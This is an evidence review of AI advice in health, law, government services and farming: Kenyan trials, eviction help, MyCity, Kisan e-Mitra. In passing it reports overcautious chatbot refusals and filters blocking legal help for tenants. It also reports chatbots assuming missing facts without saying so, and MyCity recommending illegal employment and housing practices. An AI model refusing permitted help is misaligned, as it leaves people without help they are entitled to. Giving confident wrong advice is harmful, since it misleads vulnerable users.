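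Vatsa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested PROMPTS in a randomised trial, described in *Impact evaluation of a digital health platform empowering Kenyan women*. In late 2021 they recruited 6,139 pregnant women at 40 health facilities in eight counties and invited those at half of the facilities to enrol in PROMPTS. About 85% of the women at these facilities reported receiving pregnancy messages, compared with 9% at the others. Interviewers phoned the women late in pregnancy and again seven to eight weeks after the birth. They reached at least 90% of those eligible each time, a much higher follow-up rate than in the digital lending studies.

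PROMPTS produced small gains in five of the six areas the researchers measured, including knowledge, preparation for birth and newborn care. The gains ranged from 0.06 to 0.09 standard deviations. A gain of that size would move a woman from the middle of the group to a position ahead of about 53% of it. Women's average score on questions about danger signs in pregnancy rose from 67% to 71%, and the share who arrived at a facility less than two hours before giving birth fell from 25% to 22%.

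The sixth area was whether women sought care when they had a danger sign, such as heavy bleeding or a baby with convulsions. The effect was too small to distinguish from chance, though a modest benefit remains possible. The result is disappointing because escalation should matter most in these cases. The women reported all the outcomes themselves, and the trial was too small to detect an effect on deaths or serious illness.

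The trial also can't show how much the nurses contributed, because women in the PROMPTS group received reminders, automated replies and access to nurses together. A trial comparing the service with and without nurses could measure their contribution, but it would be hard to justify ethically.

The researchers recruited both groups of women at antenatal visits to clinics that were, on average, a 24-minute journey from home. PROMPTS therefore added to care the women could already reach, and its effects might be smaller where a woman with a danger sign has nowhere to go. Smisha Agarwal of Johns Hopkins University told NPR that such services work best where the health system already functions.

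The software has changed since the trial, which took place before ChatGPT existed. According to a description on the site of MIT Solve, a programme that supports social ventures, PROMPTS now runs on technology based on Gemma, Google's family of freely downloadable language models. The newer software may understand messages better, but it can also make different mistakes, so the trial's results don't automatically apply to it.

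### An AI that checks the clinician

By contrast, patients never see the AI at Penda Health, a company that runs 16 primary care clinics in and around Nairobi. A clinical officer examines them as usual and types notes into an electronic record, and a tool called AI Consult reads the notes in the background. The versions that researchers studied ran on GPT-4o.

Each time the officer finishes part of the record, such as the symptoms, the tests or the prescription, AI Consult shows a colour. Green means it found no problem, and yellow marks a moderate concern that the officer can choose to read. Red opens a warning that the officer must acknowledge before continuing, though the officer can still keep the original decision.

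Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes a case similar to that of the parent with the feverish child. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, saw a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose and thought he had a cold. A yellow alert from the AI tool flagged his high heart rate and prompted her to check his heart. She heard an abnormal whoosh through her stethoscope and referred him to a specialist, who confirmed a heart defect. The AI's hint was valuable, but it relied on the clinic's heart-rate reading, and following it up took a stethoscope and a referral. A parent who typed "fever and stuffy nose" into a chatbot at home would probably have had no heart rate to report.

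Two studies have measured whether such hints help patients in general. The first, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025), covered 39,849 visits to 15 Penda clinics between January and April 2025. About half the officers could see AI Consult's alerts. A panel of 108 doctors graded the notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which officers had the tool.

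After a first month in which officers got used to the tool, those who had it made 32% fewer errors in taking patients' histories, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors. Korom and colleagues calculate that the tool prevented one diagnostic error for every 18 visits and one treatment error for every 14. These figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 49%. The improvement is worthwhile, but the doctors still found a treatment error in about half of the visits where an officer had AI help.

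The doctors graded what officers wrote down, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes rather than better care. They often disagreed about whether a visit contained an error. When Penda phoned patients eight days later, 3.8% of those in the AI group said they weren't feeling better, compared with 4.3% in the other group. The difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients didn't answer. OpenAI, whose model the tool used, paid for the study, selected the graders and supplied several researchers.

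Penda had to work to get officers to act on the alerts. In the first weeks, officers with the tool ended 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same as officers whose alerts were hidden. Penda made the software faster, coached officers individually and told them how they compared with their colleagues. The rate then fell to 20%, while it stayed at about 40% among officers who could not see the alerts. Treatment errors had fallen by only 4% in the first month, which could be chance, so a clinic that installed the software without the coaching might gain very little.

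Officers also seemed to learn from the tool. AI Consult's first response was red in 45% of their visits at the start of the study and 35% by the end. If officers retain what they learned, patients could benefit even on days when the software fails. But Agweyu and colleagues raise the possibility that officers who rely on AI for years could lose some of their skill.

### A randomised trial with two different answers

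In the second study, Agweyu and colleagues ran a randomised trial at all 16 Penda clinics from April to July 2025. They measured what happened to patients, which matters more than the quality of the notes. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with or without AI Consult and enrolled 9,691 patients. They phoned the patients after three and 14 days to find out whether their treatment had failed. Failure meant that a patient came back with the same symptoms, needed unplanned emergency care or suffered harm such as a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of Kenyan family doctors judged the reported failures without knowing which officers had the AI.

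Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) in the AI group and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) in the other group. The raw failure rate was slightly higher with AI, but after the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and between officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI (an odds ratio of 0.77). The 95% confidence interval, a range of values reasonably compatible with the data, ran from 0.55 to 1.08. Because that range includes 1, which would mean no difference, the trial didn't establish that the AI helped.

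The two figures can differ in direction because the groups were spread unevenly across the clinics. The researchers randomised officers rather than patients, so busy officers at one clinic can skew the split of patients there. At the Zimmerman clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without. At the Pipeline clinic, the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment fails more often at the clinics where most patients were in the AI group, the raw count makes the AI look worse than it is.

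An invented example with two clinics shows how this works.

| | Failures with AI | Failures without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic with sicker patients | 75 of 2,500 (3.0%) | 60 of 1,500 (4.0%) |
| Clinic with healthier patients | 12 of 1,500 (0.8%) | 25 of 2,500 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics together | 87 of 4,000 (2.2%) | 85 of 4,000 (2.1%) |

The AI lowers the failure rate at both clinics, but the combined rate is higher with AI because more of the AI group attended the clinic with sicker patients. The adjusted figure is fairer because it roughly compares patients at the same clinic.

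This probably explains the Penda result, but it has not been proven. In support of this explanation, Agweyu and colleagues' estimates favoured the AI at 14 of the 16 clinics. However, those estimates are not fully independent, because the statistical method pulls each clinic's estimate towards the average of all of them. The adjusted figure is the better estimate of the AI's effect, but the effect appears only after adjustment and could still be due to chance, so it is weak support for rolling out the tool to prevent treatment failure.

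News coverage can easily blur the difference between the number of treatment failures and the adjusted odds of failure. Michigan Public reports a 23% decrease in treatment failures that was not statistically significant, but that figure refers to the adjusted odds, and the AI group had more failures.

Agweyu and colleagues estimate that the AI prevented about five failures per 1,000 patients, with a plausible range from 13 prevented to one caused. They designed the trial to detect a fall in the failure rate from 2% to 1%, but an effect that large now looks unlikely. Bilal Mateen, one of the researchers, told Michigan Public that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference.

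Penda may also have had less room to improve than most clinics. It already audited its officers' work, and Korom and colleagues report that an older system of automated reminders had raised adherence to treatment guidelines from 40% to over 90%. A rural public clinic without such audits or reminders might benefit more from the AI, but it might also lack the reliable internet connection, electronic records and coaching that the tool depends on.

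Some of the trial's other results favoured the AI more clearly. The expert panel was more likely to judge the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the officer had the tool. Running the model cost 4 cents per patient, while spending on antibiotics fell by about 15 cents. A clinic wouldn't need a large health benefit to justify that running cost, though the figures leave out the cost of building and maintaining the system.

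### Good alerts that clinicians did not follow

Agweyu and colleagues also asked the panel to review 1,000 of the red alerts. The panel judged the AI's advice as follows:

- definitely safe and appropriate in 494 cases
- mostly safe and appropriate in 424
- neutral in 40
- somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 31
- unsafe and inappropriate in 11

The last two groups make up 4.2% of the alerts. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel judged 71.6% of these decisions about whether to follow the advice unjustified.

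At least 634 of the 716 unjustified decisions must have involved advice that the panel rated safe and appropriate, because it rated only 82 alerts neutral or worse. Officers fully followed only 195 alerts, so their usual mistake was to act on too little of the advice.

Officers may have had reasons that the notes didn't record. Njeri told Michigan Public that her team may see five or six patients an hour and that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time, though they are seldom wrong. Korom and colleagues found that some officers typed their notes after the patient had already gone to collect medicine, when an alert was awkward to act on. Patients may also be unable to afford a test that the AI recommends. These reasons make the officers' behaviour more understandable, but the patients still missed out on advice that an independent panel thought the officers should have followed.

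These figures matter for the common safety proposal to let AI give medical advice as long as a trained person checks it. Trained clinicians at Penda had the right advice but often didn't use it, and neither did the untrained participants in the Oxford-led trial. Having a clinician in charge doesn't guarantee that the better judgement will be followed. That depends on workload, when the alert arrives and whether a manager follows up, as the effect of Penda's coaching suggests.

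The review offers much less evidence about the opposite mistake, when clinicians accept bad advice from an AI. Only 42 of the alerts were at all unsafe or inappropriate, too few to measure reliably how often officers reject such advice. Officers who are slow to follow good alerts may also be slow to follow bad ones, which would protect patients from the AI's errors but also deprive them of much of its benefit.

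Across both groups in the trial, 27 patients went to hospital and six died, but independent reviewers judged that the AI had caused none of these events. Still, a trial of this size can't rule out rare harm. As a rule of thumb, if an event never happens among *n* people, its true rate could still be as high as about 3 ÷ *n*. For the 4,693 patients in the AI group, that is about one in 1,560. Penda has around 400,000 visits a year, so that rate would mean about 250 seriously harmed patients a year, though the real number may well be zero.

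### Why none of this tests AI in place of a clinician

In both Penda studies, every patient saw a clinical officer who asked questions, examined them and could prescribe treatment. The AI read the officer's notes, which included measurements and test results that patients could not have supplied alone. Since both groups had an officer, comparing them shows what AI adds to a clinician's care, not how patients would have done with AI alone. Without a clinician, they could have done much worse, even though the AI's alerts were mostly good.

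The patients also differed from those for whom AI would most often have to stand in for a doctor. They had already reached an urban Penda clinic with a laboratory and a pharmacy on site, and the trial excluded anyone who needed immediate emergency treatment or referral.

The PROMPTS trial compared clinics with messages to clinics without them, and the Oxford-led trial compared chatbots with web searches for people who weren't ill. To learn whether a chatbot helps parents who live a day's travel from a doctor, researchers would have to offer one to some villages without a clinic, chosen at random, and not to others. They would need to follow every sick child in both groups, including those who never reached care, and count deaths and late arrivals at hospital as well as satisfied users. Because deaths are rare even where care is poor, such a trial would probably need tens of thousands of families.

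## AI legal advice for people without a lawyer

No completed randomised trial appears to have measured whether AI legal advice changes the outcome of a case. The available studies mostly measure how accurate the advice is, how much people trust it and what happens to court papers that look AI-written. Courts record how each case ends, so it should be easier to learn whether AI legal advice helps people than whether AI health advice does.

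Mistakes during an eviction can do lasting damage. Suppose a tenant in Los Angeles has a lease that forbids pets, but her landlord told her when she moved in that her dog was fine. He now gives her a notice to remove the dog within three days or leave. She doesn't have to move out yet, because he must first sue her and win. She can't afford a lawyer, so she asks a chatbot whether he can evict her. In New York's eviction cases in 2013, 98% of tenants had no lawyer either, according to Lou and Shin's *Legal Reasoning Is Not Lawyering* (2026).

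### What the tenant leaves out

The tenant writes that her landlord allowed the dog and then changed his mind. She doesn't mention which state she lives in, when the notice arrived or whether the lease requires changes to be in writing.

In *Objection Overruled!* (2024), Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues put almost the same question, about a UK tenant, to a property lawyer and to OpenAI's GPT-4o. GPT-4o answered that spoken permission could change the contract if the tenant had evidence of it. The lawyer thought this would be hard to argue, and warned that the lease might allow only written changes and that the UK Supreme Court had upheld such clauses. GPT-4o didn't mention these clauses, though one could decide the case. Neither answer would help a tenant in Los Angeles, where different law applies. A chatbot that applies the law of the wrong place does little harm at this stage, provided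 the tenant notices.

In another question, the user gave the wrong name for a traffic law. The lawyer worked out which act the user probably meant, but GPT-4o repeated the wrong name and based its answer on it.

Lou and Shin use "lawyering" to mean finding the facts that matter in a client's story and putting them in a usable order. They argue that tests of legal AI don't measure this work because experts have already tidied the questions. In one experiment they cite, ordinary people and lawyers drafted claims from the same facts. Retired judges, who didn't know who had written each claim, rated the ordinary people's claims lower overall. In another experiment, language models given incomplete requests answered 41.1% of the time by assuming the missing facts without saying so.

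Lou and Shin also predict that better models could widen the gap between people with lawyers and people without. This prediction is more speculative and rests partly on a 2025 finding that training models to reason made them worse at holding back an answer when they lacked information. A chatbot that asked the tenant where she lives and what her lease says would close much of the gap, and newer models may ask such questions more often.

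### How accurate the answers are

Models still make many mistakes on expert-written questions. For *Legal Research Bench* (2026), the testing company Vals AI gave 13 models 413 questions about US law, along with tools for searching the web and past cases. The best, Claude Opus 4.8, answered 42.9% fully correctly. The grading was strict, since one missing authority could fail an otherwise good answer, and Anthropic has since released stronger models. Longer tasks are harder still. *AI, Specialization, and the Organization of Knowledge Work* (Zhang, Esposito and Yang, 2026) reports an October 2026 test in which the leading model fully completed only about a quarter of the tasks.

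These tests used lawyers' problems, not messages from people in trouble, so the error rate for a tenant's question could be higher or lower. Many tenants need simpler help, and a chatbot that can't reconcile two conflicting appeal rulings may still explain an eviction notice correctly.

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best on the multiple-choice questions, answering 90.5% correctly, but its written answers scored 0.447 on an automated measure of correctness. That score isn't a percentage of right answers, but it is a reason not to treat the multiple-choice result as a measure of how well the model advises people. In *Assessing the Reliability of Large Language Models in the Bengali Legal Context* (2025), lawyers graded four models' answers to 50 questions and gave the highest marks to OpenAI's GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that is now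 well out of date.

Neither study followed anyone who acted on an answer, so it is still unclear whether legal-aid chatbots in Africa, India or Latin America help people keep their homes or recover unpaid wages.

### Whether the tenant can judge the answer

Schneiders and colleagues tested how people without legal training react to such answers. They took 18 questions about traffic, planning and property law, modelled on real ones from Reddit, and collected one answer to each from GPT-4o and one from a lawyer. Across three experiments, 288 adults in the UK read the answers. In the first two, they rated from 1 to 9 how confident they would feel acting on each answer.

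| Experiment | Participants | GPT-4o's answers | Lawyers' answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, source hidden | 50 | 7.23 | 6.74 |
| 1, source shown | 50 | 7.42 | 7.30 |
| 2, source hidden | 78 | 7.08 | 6.82 |

People who didn't know the source preferred GPT-4o's answers to lawyers' answers by a small but repeatable margin. Those who knew the source trusted both about equally. In the third experiment, 110 people could tell them apart better than chance, so mistaking AI for a lawyer doesn't fully explain the preference.

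The high ratings for both sources are more worrying than the small difference between them. In one question, a council had told a homeowner that a planned metal fence broke its rules. GPT-4o advised the homeowner to comply. The lawyer explained that the homeowner normally needed no permission, because national rules limit a fence's height but not its colour or material, except in places such as conservation areas. A homeowner who trusted GPT-4o might have given up a legal fence without learning of the mistake.

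The participants had nothing at stake, and people with a real dispute might check more carefully. In *Credible, Not Always Correct*, Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026) looked for evidence of this in what Reddit users wrote about their own cases. They collected 10,289 possibly relevant posts from three legal forums and three AI forums, dated January 2023 to January 2026. A language model picked out likely first-person accounts of using AI on a real legal matter, and two researchers reviewed them. This left 153 accounts, 34 of them about housing.

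Only 17.3% of the accounts described an independent check, such as asking a second chatbot, a lawyer or an official source. In 19.6%, users asked other Reddit users to assess the advice while they could still change course. Most accounts mentioned neither. Some users may have checked without writing about it, so the true share is probably higher. But people who post about their legal problems on Reddit are unusually willing to ask strangers for help, so people who use a chatbot privately may check less.

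The quality of help from Reddit depended on the forum. Most of the discussion took place in the AI forums, where 11% of comments addressed the substance of the problem, compared with about two-thirds in the legal forums.

### A letter to the landlord

The tenant next asks the chatbot to write to her landlord. Drafting was the most common use of AI in the Reddit accounts, appearing in 77% of them. A formal letter can work even if nobody checks its legal claims. One user reported that a landlord waived a fee within minutes of receiving a letter that cited legislation.

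A polite letter can also lose the case by admitting a breach. If the chatbot writes, "I understand that my dog breaches the lease, and I ask for another month," the landlord can show this to a judge as the tenant's own admission. The tenant can later explain that the landlord had allowed the dog, but she can't take the letter back. A lawyer would probably start with the landlord's permission and concede nothing.

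The tenant may also have told the chatbot things she would never tell the landlord. If she tells a lawyer in confidence that she never had permission for a second dog, legal privilege generally prevents the landlord from forcing either of them to reveal it. A chatbot isn't a lawyer, so she shouldn't assume her chat history has the same protection.

### The court deadline

If the landlord sues, the tenant must file a written answer within days. In California she can use a standard form, UD-105, which is mostly boxes to tick. An AI adviser could help by explaining the defences on the form and checking the landlord's notice for legal defects. The Stanford Legal Design Lab, which develops tools for people in court, has proposed using AI this way, but with a legal clinic volunteer using the tool alongside the tenant.

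The most damaging mistake would be a wrong deadline. California usually gives defendants 30 days to answer an ordinary civil lawsuit, but much less time to answer an eviction case. If a chatbot told a tenant facing eviction that she had 30 days, she could lose her home by relying on it. According to the Stanford Legal Design Lab, tenants who miss the deadline often lose by default, without a judge considering their side, and law enforcement can then remove them and their belongings.

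The tenant can ask the court to set the default judgment aside. But she has to find out about it in time, file another set of papers and persuade a judge to reopen the case. Even if she succeeds, someone else may already be living in the flat.

A lawyer would have tracked the deadline and could speak for the tenant at the hearing, where her case may depend on questioning the landlord about what he promised. A chatbot can suggest questions, but she would have to ask them herself, perhaps facing a landlord's lawyer who handles such hearings every week.

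### Invented cases in court filings

Chatbots sometimes invent court decisions with plausible names and dates. The tenant is unlikely to need to cite decisions on a form with boxes, but she might cite some in a motion to reopen her case or in an appeal.

The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of rulings in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-fabricated material. The legal data company Vaquill (2026) counted 1,492 US rulings in it on 12 October 2026, of which 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers. A year earlier, Pfefferkorn (2025), in *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, had found 160 involving self-represented people and 114 involving lawyers. Both counts have grown about fivefold, but they don't give an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many invented cases went unnoticed.

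Most litigants who are caught get off lightly. The database lists 35 rulings about self-represented people from 31 March to 8 April 2026:

- In 16, the court gave a warning or reprimand.
- In 9, the database records no penalty.
- In 4, a court dismissed the person's case or approved its dismissal.
- In the other 6, courts struck out or disregarded filings, demanded an explanation or considered an order to pay the other side's costs.

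Fines are less common. Bloomberg Government's *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs* counted at least 24 self-represented ("pro se") people in the US whom courts had fined since mid-2023 over their use of AI. Losing the case can be far worse. In April 2026, an Oregon appeals court ended one litigant's challenge to a state commission because the filing cited fabricated cases. Two of the other dismissals that spring were "with prejudice", which bars the person from bringing the same claim again.

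Lawyers make the same mistake, but they are accountable for it. Vaquill found that 116 of the 587 rulings about lawyers included a professional sanction, and a client can also file a complaint or sue for malpractice. The tenant signs her own filings and is held responsible for the chatbot's errors, while many legal AI products disclaim responsibility for them in their terms of service.

### How cases end when people use AI

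The best evidence on outcomes comes from US federal courts. *Access to Justice in the Age of AI* (Shah and Levy, 2026) found that the share of non-prisoner civil cases brought by people without lawyers stayed at about 11% for nearly two decades, but had reached 16.8% by the 2025 fiscal year. In a random sample of complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, software detected AI-generated text in 18% of those from early 2026 and almost none of those from before ChatGPT.

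AI probably caused part of this increase. Zhang and colleagues compared these cases with petitions from prisoners, who have little access to chatbots, and found that self-representation rose 6.6 percentage points more among non-prisoners. The difference was 5.7 points after they allowed for an earlier upward trend. Because the number of cases with lawyers hardly changed, many of the new plaintiffs may be people who would not otherwise have sued.

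*The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) examined whether AI-written complaints did better than others. Since plaintiffs don't report using AI, the study flagged complaints with three features common in AI writing: sentences of similar length, frequent use of certain words and a varied vocabulary. The comparison covers finished civil rights and similar cases in which plaintiffs wrote free text instead of filling in a form.

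| Result | AI-flagged complaints | Other complaints |
|---|---|---|
| Court dismissed the case | 61.1% | 53.6% |
| Case ended before the defendant answered | 47.8% | 39.0% |
| Plaintiff won, among cases with a clear judgment | 6.4% | 8.4% |

The flagged complaints cited more law but failed more often. The difference in wins could easily be due to chance, because only 47 flagged cases reached a clear judgment. The evidence for a difference in dismissals is stronger, but it doesn't show that AI weakened anyone's case. AI may have encouraged people with weak claims to file. The flag is also imprecise, since some complaints filed before ChatGPT's release had the same features.

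Shah and Levy found little change in results overall. Judges dismissed about 60% of self-represented cases before AI and 63% afterwards, according to eDiscovery Today's *Spike in Pro Se Filings* (2026). Cohen-Sasson points out that if the chance of success stays about the same while many more people sue, more people win. More also lose, after spending time on the case and paying a $405 filing fee unless the court waives it. The share of self-represented plaintiffs with a fee waiver fell from 42.3% to 35.9%, which suggests that the newcomers are not mainly the poorest.

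None of this applies easily to the tenant, who is defending a case in a state court, because the increase in federal courts came almost entirely from people starting lawsuits. The Reddit accounts are closer to her situation, and 44% of those about housing described a good outcome. But people like to share victories, and nobody verified the accounts. Owens and colleagues put the ratio of good to bad outcomes at roughly 20 to 1, while their breakdown by type of opponent implies about 53 good outcomes to 5 bad ones. In that breakdown, half the users whose opponent had no lawyer reported a good result, compared with about a quarter of those whose opponent had one.

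A study of legal help without AI gives more reason for caution. Researchers in Arizona sent tenants facing eviction a link to a website that explained possible defences, offered text reminders and filled in court forms. The National Coalition for a Civil Right to Counsel's *Study finds self-help assistance caused harm for AZ tenants* (2025) reports that the website had no overall effect on court attendance or case results. But Hispanic tenants became more likely to be ordered out of their homes, and tenants of corporate landlords became less likely to have their cases dropped.

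The researchers suggest that some tenants would otherwise have paid or settled, and that contesting the case provoked landlords but wasn't enough to win. The coalition has an interest in this finding because it campaigns for a right to a lawyer. Results for subgroups are also often less reliable than overall ones. If the explanation is right, though, even accurate advice about their rights could leave tenants worse off when nobody helps them use those rights.

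A randomised trial in Los Angeles may provide better evidence. Bernal and Caspi (2026) registered the trial, *Reducing Barriers to Participation in Eviction Court*, which will measure how many tenants file an answer, lose by default, have their cases dismissed or face a removal order. It appears to be the trial Stanford University (2026) describes, which tests clearer eviction notices, text reminders and free online access to court documents. The Stanford team is also piloting AI that helps court staff find legal errors in default judgments before the court enters them. This could protect tenants who never used a chatbot, but it won't show whether a chatbot's advice helps.

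### Rules that reserve legal advice for lawyers

Many jurisdictions ban the unauthorised practice of law, which can include giving people advice about their own cases without a licence. How far these rules cover chatbots is unsettled. Bloomberg Government reports that New York legislators are considering a bill that would ban generative AI from giving legal advice and let people sue the owners of chatbots that do. It also describes an insurer's lawsuit against OpenAI for unauthorised practice. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT persuaded a woman to fire her lawyer and reopen a disability claim she had already settled.

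Supporters of such rules can point to evidence that clients can't judge the advice they get. People in the British experiments were willing to act on poor answers, and most Reddit accounts didn't mention checking the answers. Bad filings also make work for court staff, judges and opponents. Shah and Levy found that by mid-2025, self-represented cases were generating 158% more entries in each court's records during their first six months than before AI. Some judges do see benefits. In Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions*, a federal magistrate judge in New York reports that filings from people without lawyers have improved, but also that some cite invented cases.

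Opponents of a ban on AI legal advice reply that it wouldn't provide anyone with a lawyer. Amir, Chriki and Omer (2026), in *Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services*, argue that making a lawyer supervise every answer would bring back the cost that excludes people now. In their example, an airline won't refund a passenger's $50 ticket. Paying a lawyer $500 to recover it makes no sense, but paying $10 for AI help might. With a 60% chance of winning, the claim would be worth $30 on average, which is $20 more than the AI help costs.

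Amir and colleagues use the same example to show the danger of a hidden risk. Even a 1% chance of a $3,000 penalty for AI errors would add $30 to the average cost of suing, and the passenger would lose $10 on average. A passenger who knew about the risk could check the citations or drop the claim, but one who didn't would go ahead with it.

Restrictions can also harm users. In the Reddit accounts, 19.6% of users described a chatbot refusing to help or safety filters getting in the way, more than the 13.1% who described invented or incorrect law. A refusal is harmless if the user can call a lawyer, but a tenant with no lawyer and a few days to answer a lawsuit could end up with a default judgment, just as if the chatbot had given the wrong date.

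Schneiders and colleagues cite a series of workshops in which legal professionals preferred that chatbots state facts about the law without advising on a particular case. Under that rule, a chatbot could tell the tenant how to file an answer, but not whether her landlord's spoken permission is worth fighting over. The Arizona website offered roughly this kind of help, and tenants did no better on average. The rule might therefore prevent some bad advice but do little to help tenants win.

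## AI answers in place of absent officials

Officials explain the rules, but they also have the legal power to decide claims, register land and bind the state. A chatbot can usually provide only the explanation. A tenant with good legal advice can at least file a form or turn up in court herself, but someone seeking a disability benefit or a land title still needs an official to grant it.

New York City's technology office put the application for childcare assistance online in 2023. The form didn't check a family's income or a child's age, and 46% of the 140,760 applications received by October 2025 were ineligible. The office argued that it couldn't add a check, because state rules make the local social services district "solely responsible" for deciding who is eligible. But the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation’s MyCity System*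 (2025) says that software may warn applicants that they seem ineligible, though it may not reject them.

Warnings would probably save many families a wasted application. But the office also pointed out that the rules allow exceptions, such as for homeless families and children with special needs. A family that gives up after a mistaken warning loses the benefit without receiving a decision it could appeal.

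Governments can also give software authority. The World Bank describes a chatbot at Singapore's tax authority that lets people change their payment plans and pay what they owe. In South Africa, an automated system completed 5.8 million tax assessments in 2025 and paid out more than $580 million in refunds within 72 hours. Only a government can grant this authority, so a general chatbot can't gain it by becoming more accurate.

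### A benefits enquiry, step by step

An English case shows what can go wrong when someone asks about a benefit. The court called the claimant K. She had a job, cared for two disabled sons on her own and received Universal Credit, a benefit for people on low incomes, from the Department for Work and Pensions. Her younger son was studying while doing an apprenticeship, and she wanted to know whether she should still receive the payments for him. K asked officials. If she had asked a general chatbot, the enquiry would have gone like this:

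1. K describes her son's course. The type of apprenticeship decides the question, but she may not know that she needs to mention it.
2. The chatbot explains the rule and tells her whether the payments should continue.
3. She reports the details to the department, which doesn't see what she typed into the chatbot.
4. An official decides what to pay her.
5. If she disagrees, she asks the department to look again, usually within a month, and can then appeal to a tribunal.

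A wrong answer from the chatbot at step 2 could cost her money. She might give up payments she was owed, and nobody would notice, or she might keep taking payments after they should have stopped and build up a debt.

According to the *Note on R (K) v Secretary of State for Work and Pensions* (2023) by Public Law Project, the charity that represented K, she gave the Department for Work and Pensions all the necessary details and repeatedly asked whether her payments were correct. Officials wrongly assured her that they were. Eighteen months later, the department told her it had overpaid her by £8,623.20 and wanted the money back. Repaying it at about £50 a month would have taken around 14 years.

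Correct information wouldn't necessarily have helped K at that point. The department's published guidance allowed officials to waive such debts, but they wrongly told her they couldn't. A chatbot with access to the guidance could have pointed out the mistake. But K and a local advice centre had already sent requests that followed the guidance, and the department didn't consider them until it received a letter threatening legal action. It then refused to waive the debt three times. The department also had an unpublished waiver policy that differed from the published one, and a chatbot would have had no access to it.

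K's appeal failed too. Although the tribunal judge found that she had taken all reasonable steps to check her entitlement, the tribunal had no power to cancel the debt. A chatbot might have helped her write a better appeal, but she needed lawyers to bring a High Court case.

### Government chatbots in New York and India

New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. Journalists who tested it in 2024 found that it recommended breaking the law. According to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026), it suggested that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers and shops could refuse cash.

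Eric Adams, then the mayor, promised to fix the problems. The city improved some answers, seemed to restrict the questions the chatbot would answer, and added a notice telling users not to treat the responses as legal advice. In March 2025 it expanded the chatbot to cover city services in general.

The city's technology office and its auditors disagreed about how well the chatbot worked by then. The office put the chatbot's accuracy above 95%, but the New York City Comptroller recalculated the figure for August 2025 using every question asked and got between 84.8% and 92.7%. Users asked more than 2,200 questions that July and August but rated only 70 answers, 50 of them negatively. The auditors concluded that 71% of the people who gave feedback were dissatisfied, while the office divided the negative ratings by all questions and got about 2%. Neither number is much use as a measure of accuracy,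 because about 97% of answers received no rating and users who were happy with a wrong answer, such as an employer told he could keep some of the tips, had no reason to complain.

In the auditors' own tests, the chatbot refused a question about business rubbish collection, then answered it in detail when they asked again. It gave no useful reply to a question about summer camps for a "kid 5 year old", but gave a detailed one when the auditors changed the phrase to "5 year old kid". People who write imperfect English were more likely to get no useful reply, and they may be among those who most need help with city rules.

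In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February. The journalists and auditors tested the chatbot's answers but didn't track the businesses that used it, so it is unclear how many broke the law because of it. In July, City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) found no sign that the city had set up a legally required office to examine such systems.

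India's Kisan e-Mitra has reached far more people. The agriculture ministry launched it in September 2023 to handle farmers' questions and complaints about a national income-support scheme, and added more advanced AI in February 2024. It works in 11 Indian languages. In the 186 days after the upgrade, it handled about 2.7 million queries, roughly 14,500 a day. The World Bank takes the number from a blog post by the non-profit Wadhwani AI and adds that it was nearly seven times what staff could have processed by hand.

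Those queries are good evidence that farmers will use such a service, but they don't show how many problems it solved. A farmer whose payments have stopped because of a mistake in the land records needs someone to correct it. If nobody does, the farmer may ask again next week and add to the number of queries. The World Bank gives no figure for payments restored. Independent evaluations might supply one, but *Open Veins of AI Auditing* (Galdon Clavell and Magaard, 2026) found fewer than twenty published audits and assessments of deployed AI systems across Africa, Latin America, the Caribbean and South and Southeast Asia in the past decade.

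### Advice for farmers

AI has a better chance of replacing an agricultural extension officer, a state adviser who helps farmers with seeds, fertiliser and pests. These officers mostly provide information, which farmers can usually act on without anyone's permission. Officers are also scarce. India has about one for every 5,000 farmers, although its guidelines recommend one per 400 in hilly areas and one per 750 to 1,100 elsewhere. In Nigeria, one officer may serve 5,000 to 10,000 farmers.

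The World Bank collects several results from digital advice services.

| Service | Reported result | How strong the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual Agronomist, seven African countries | Yields 1.4 to 1.9 times those of neighbours who didn't use it; profits 2.7 to 4.7 times their earlier level | Weak: farmers chose whether to join |
| NextGen Agroadvisory, Ethiopia | Wheat yields up 38% among more than 50,000 farmers | Uncertain: no random assignment mentioned |
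| Ama Krushi, Odisha, India | Larger harvests and fewer severe crop losses; benefits worth 9 to 15 times the cost | Stronger: a randomised trial, but of a service that began without AI |

The evidence is weakest for the largest gains. Farmers who sign up for an AI service, like M-PESA's users, may have been better off than their neighbours to begin with, so comparing the two groups could overstate the service's effect. If a farmer's profits rise after joining, better rain or higher crop prices could also explain the increase.

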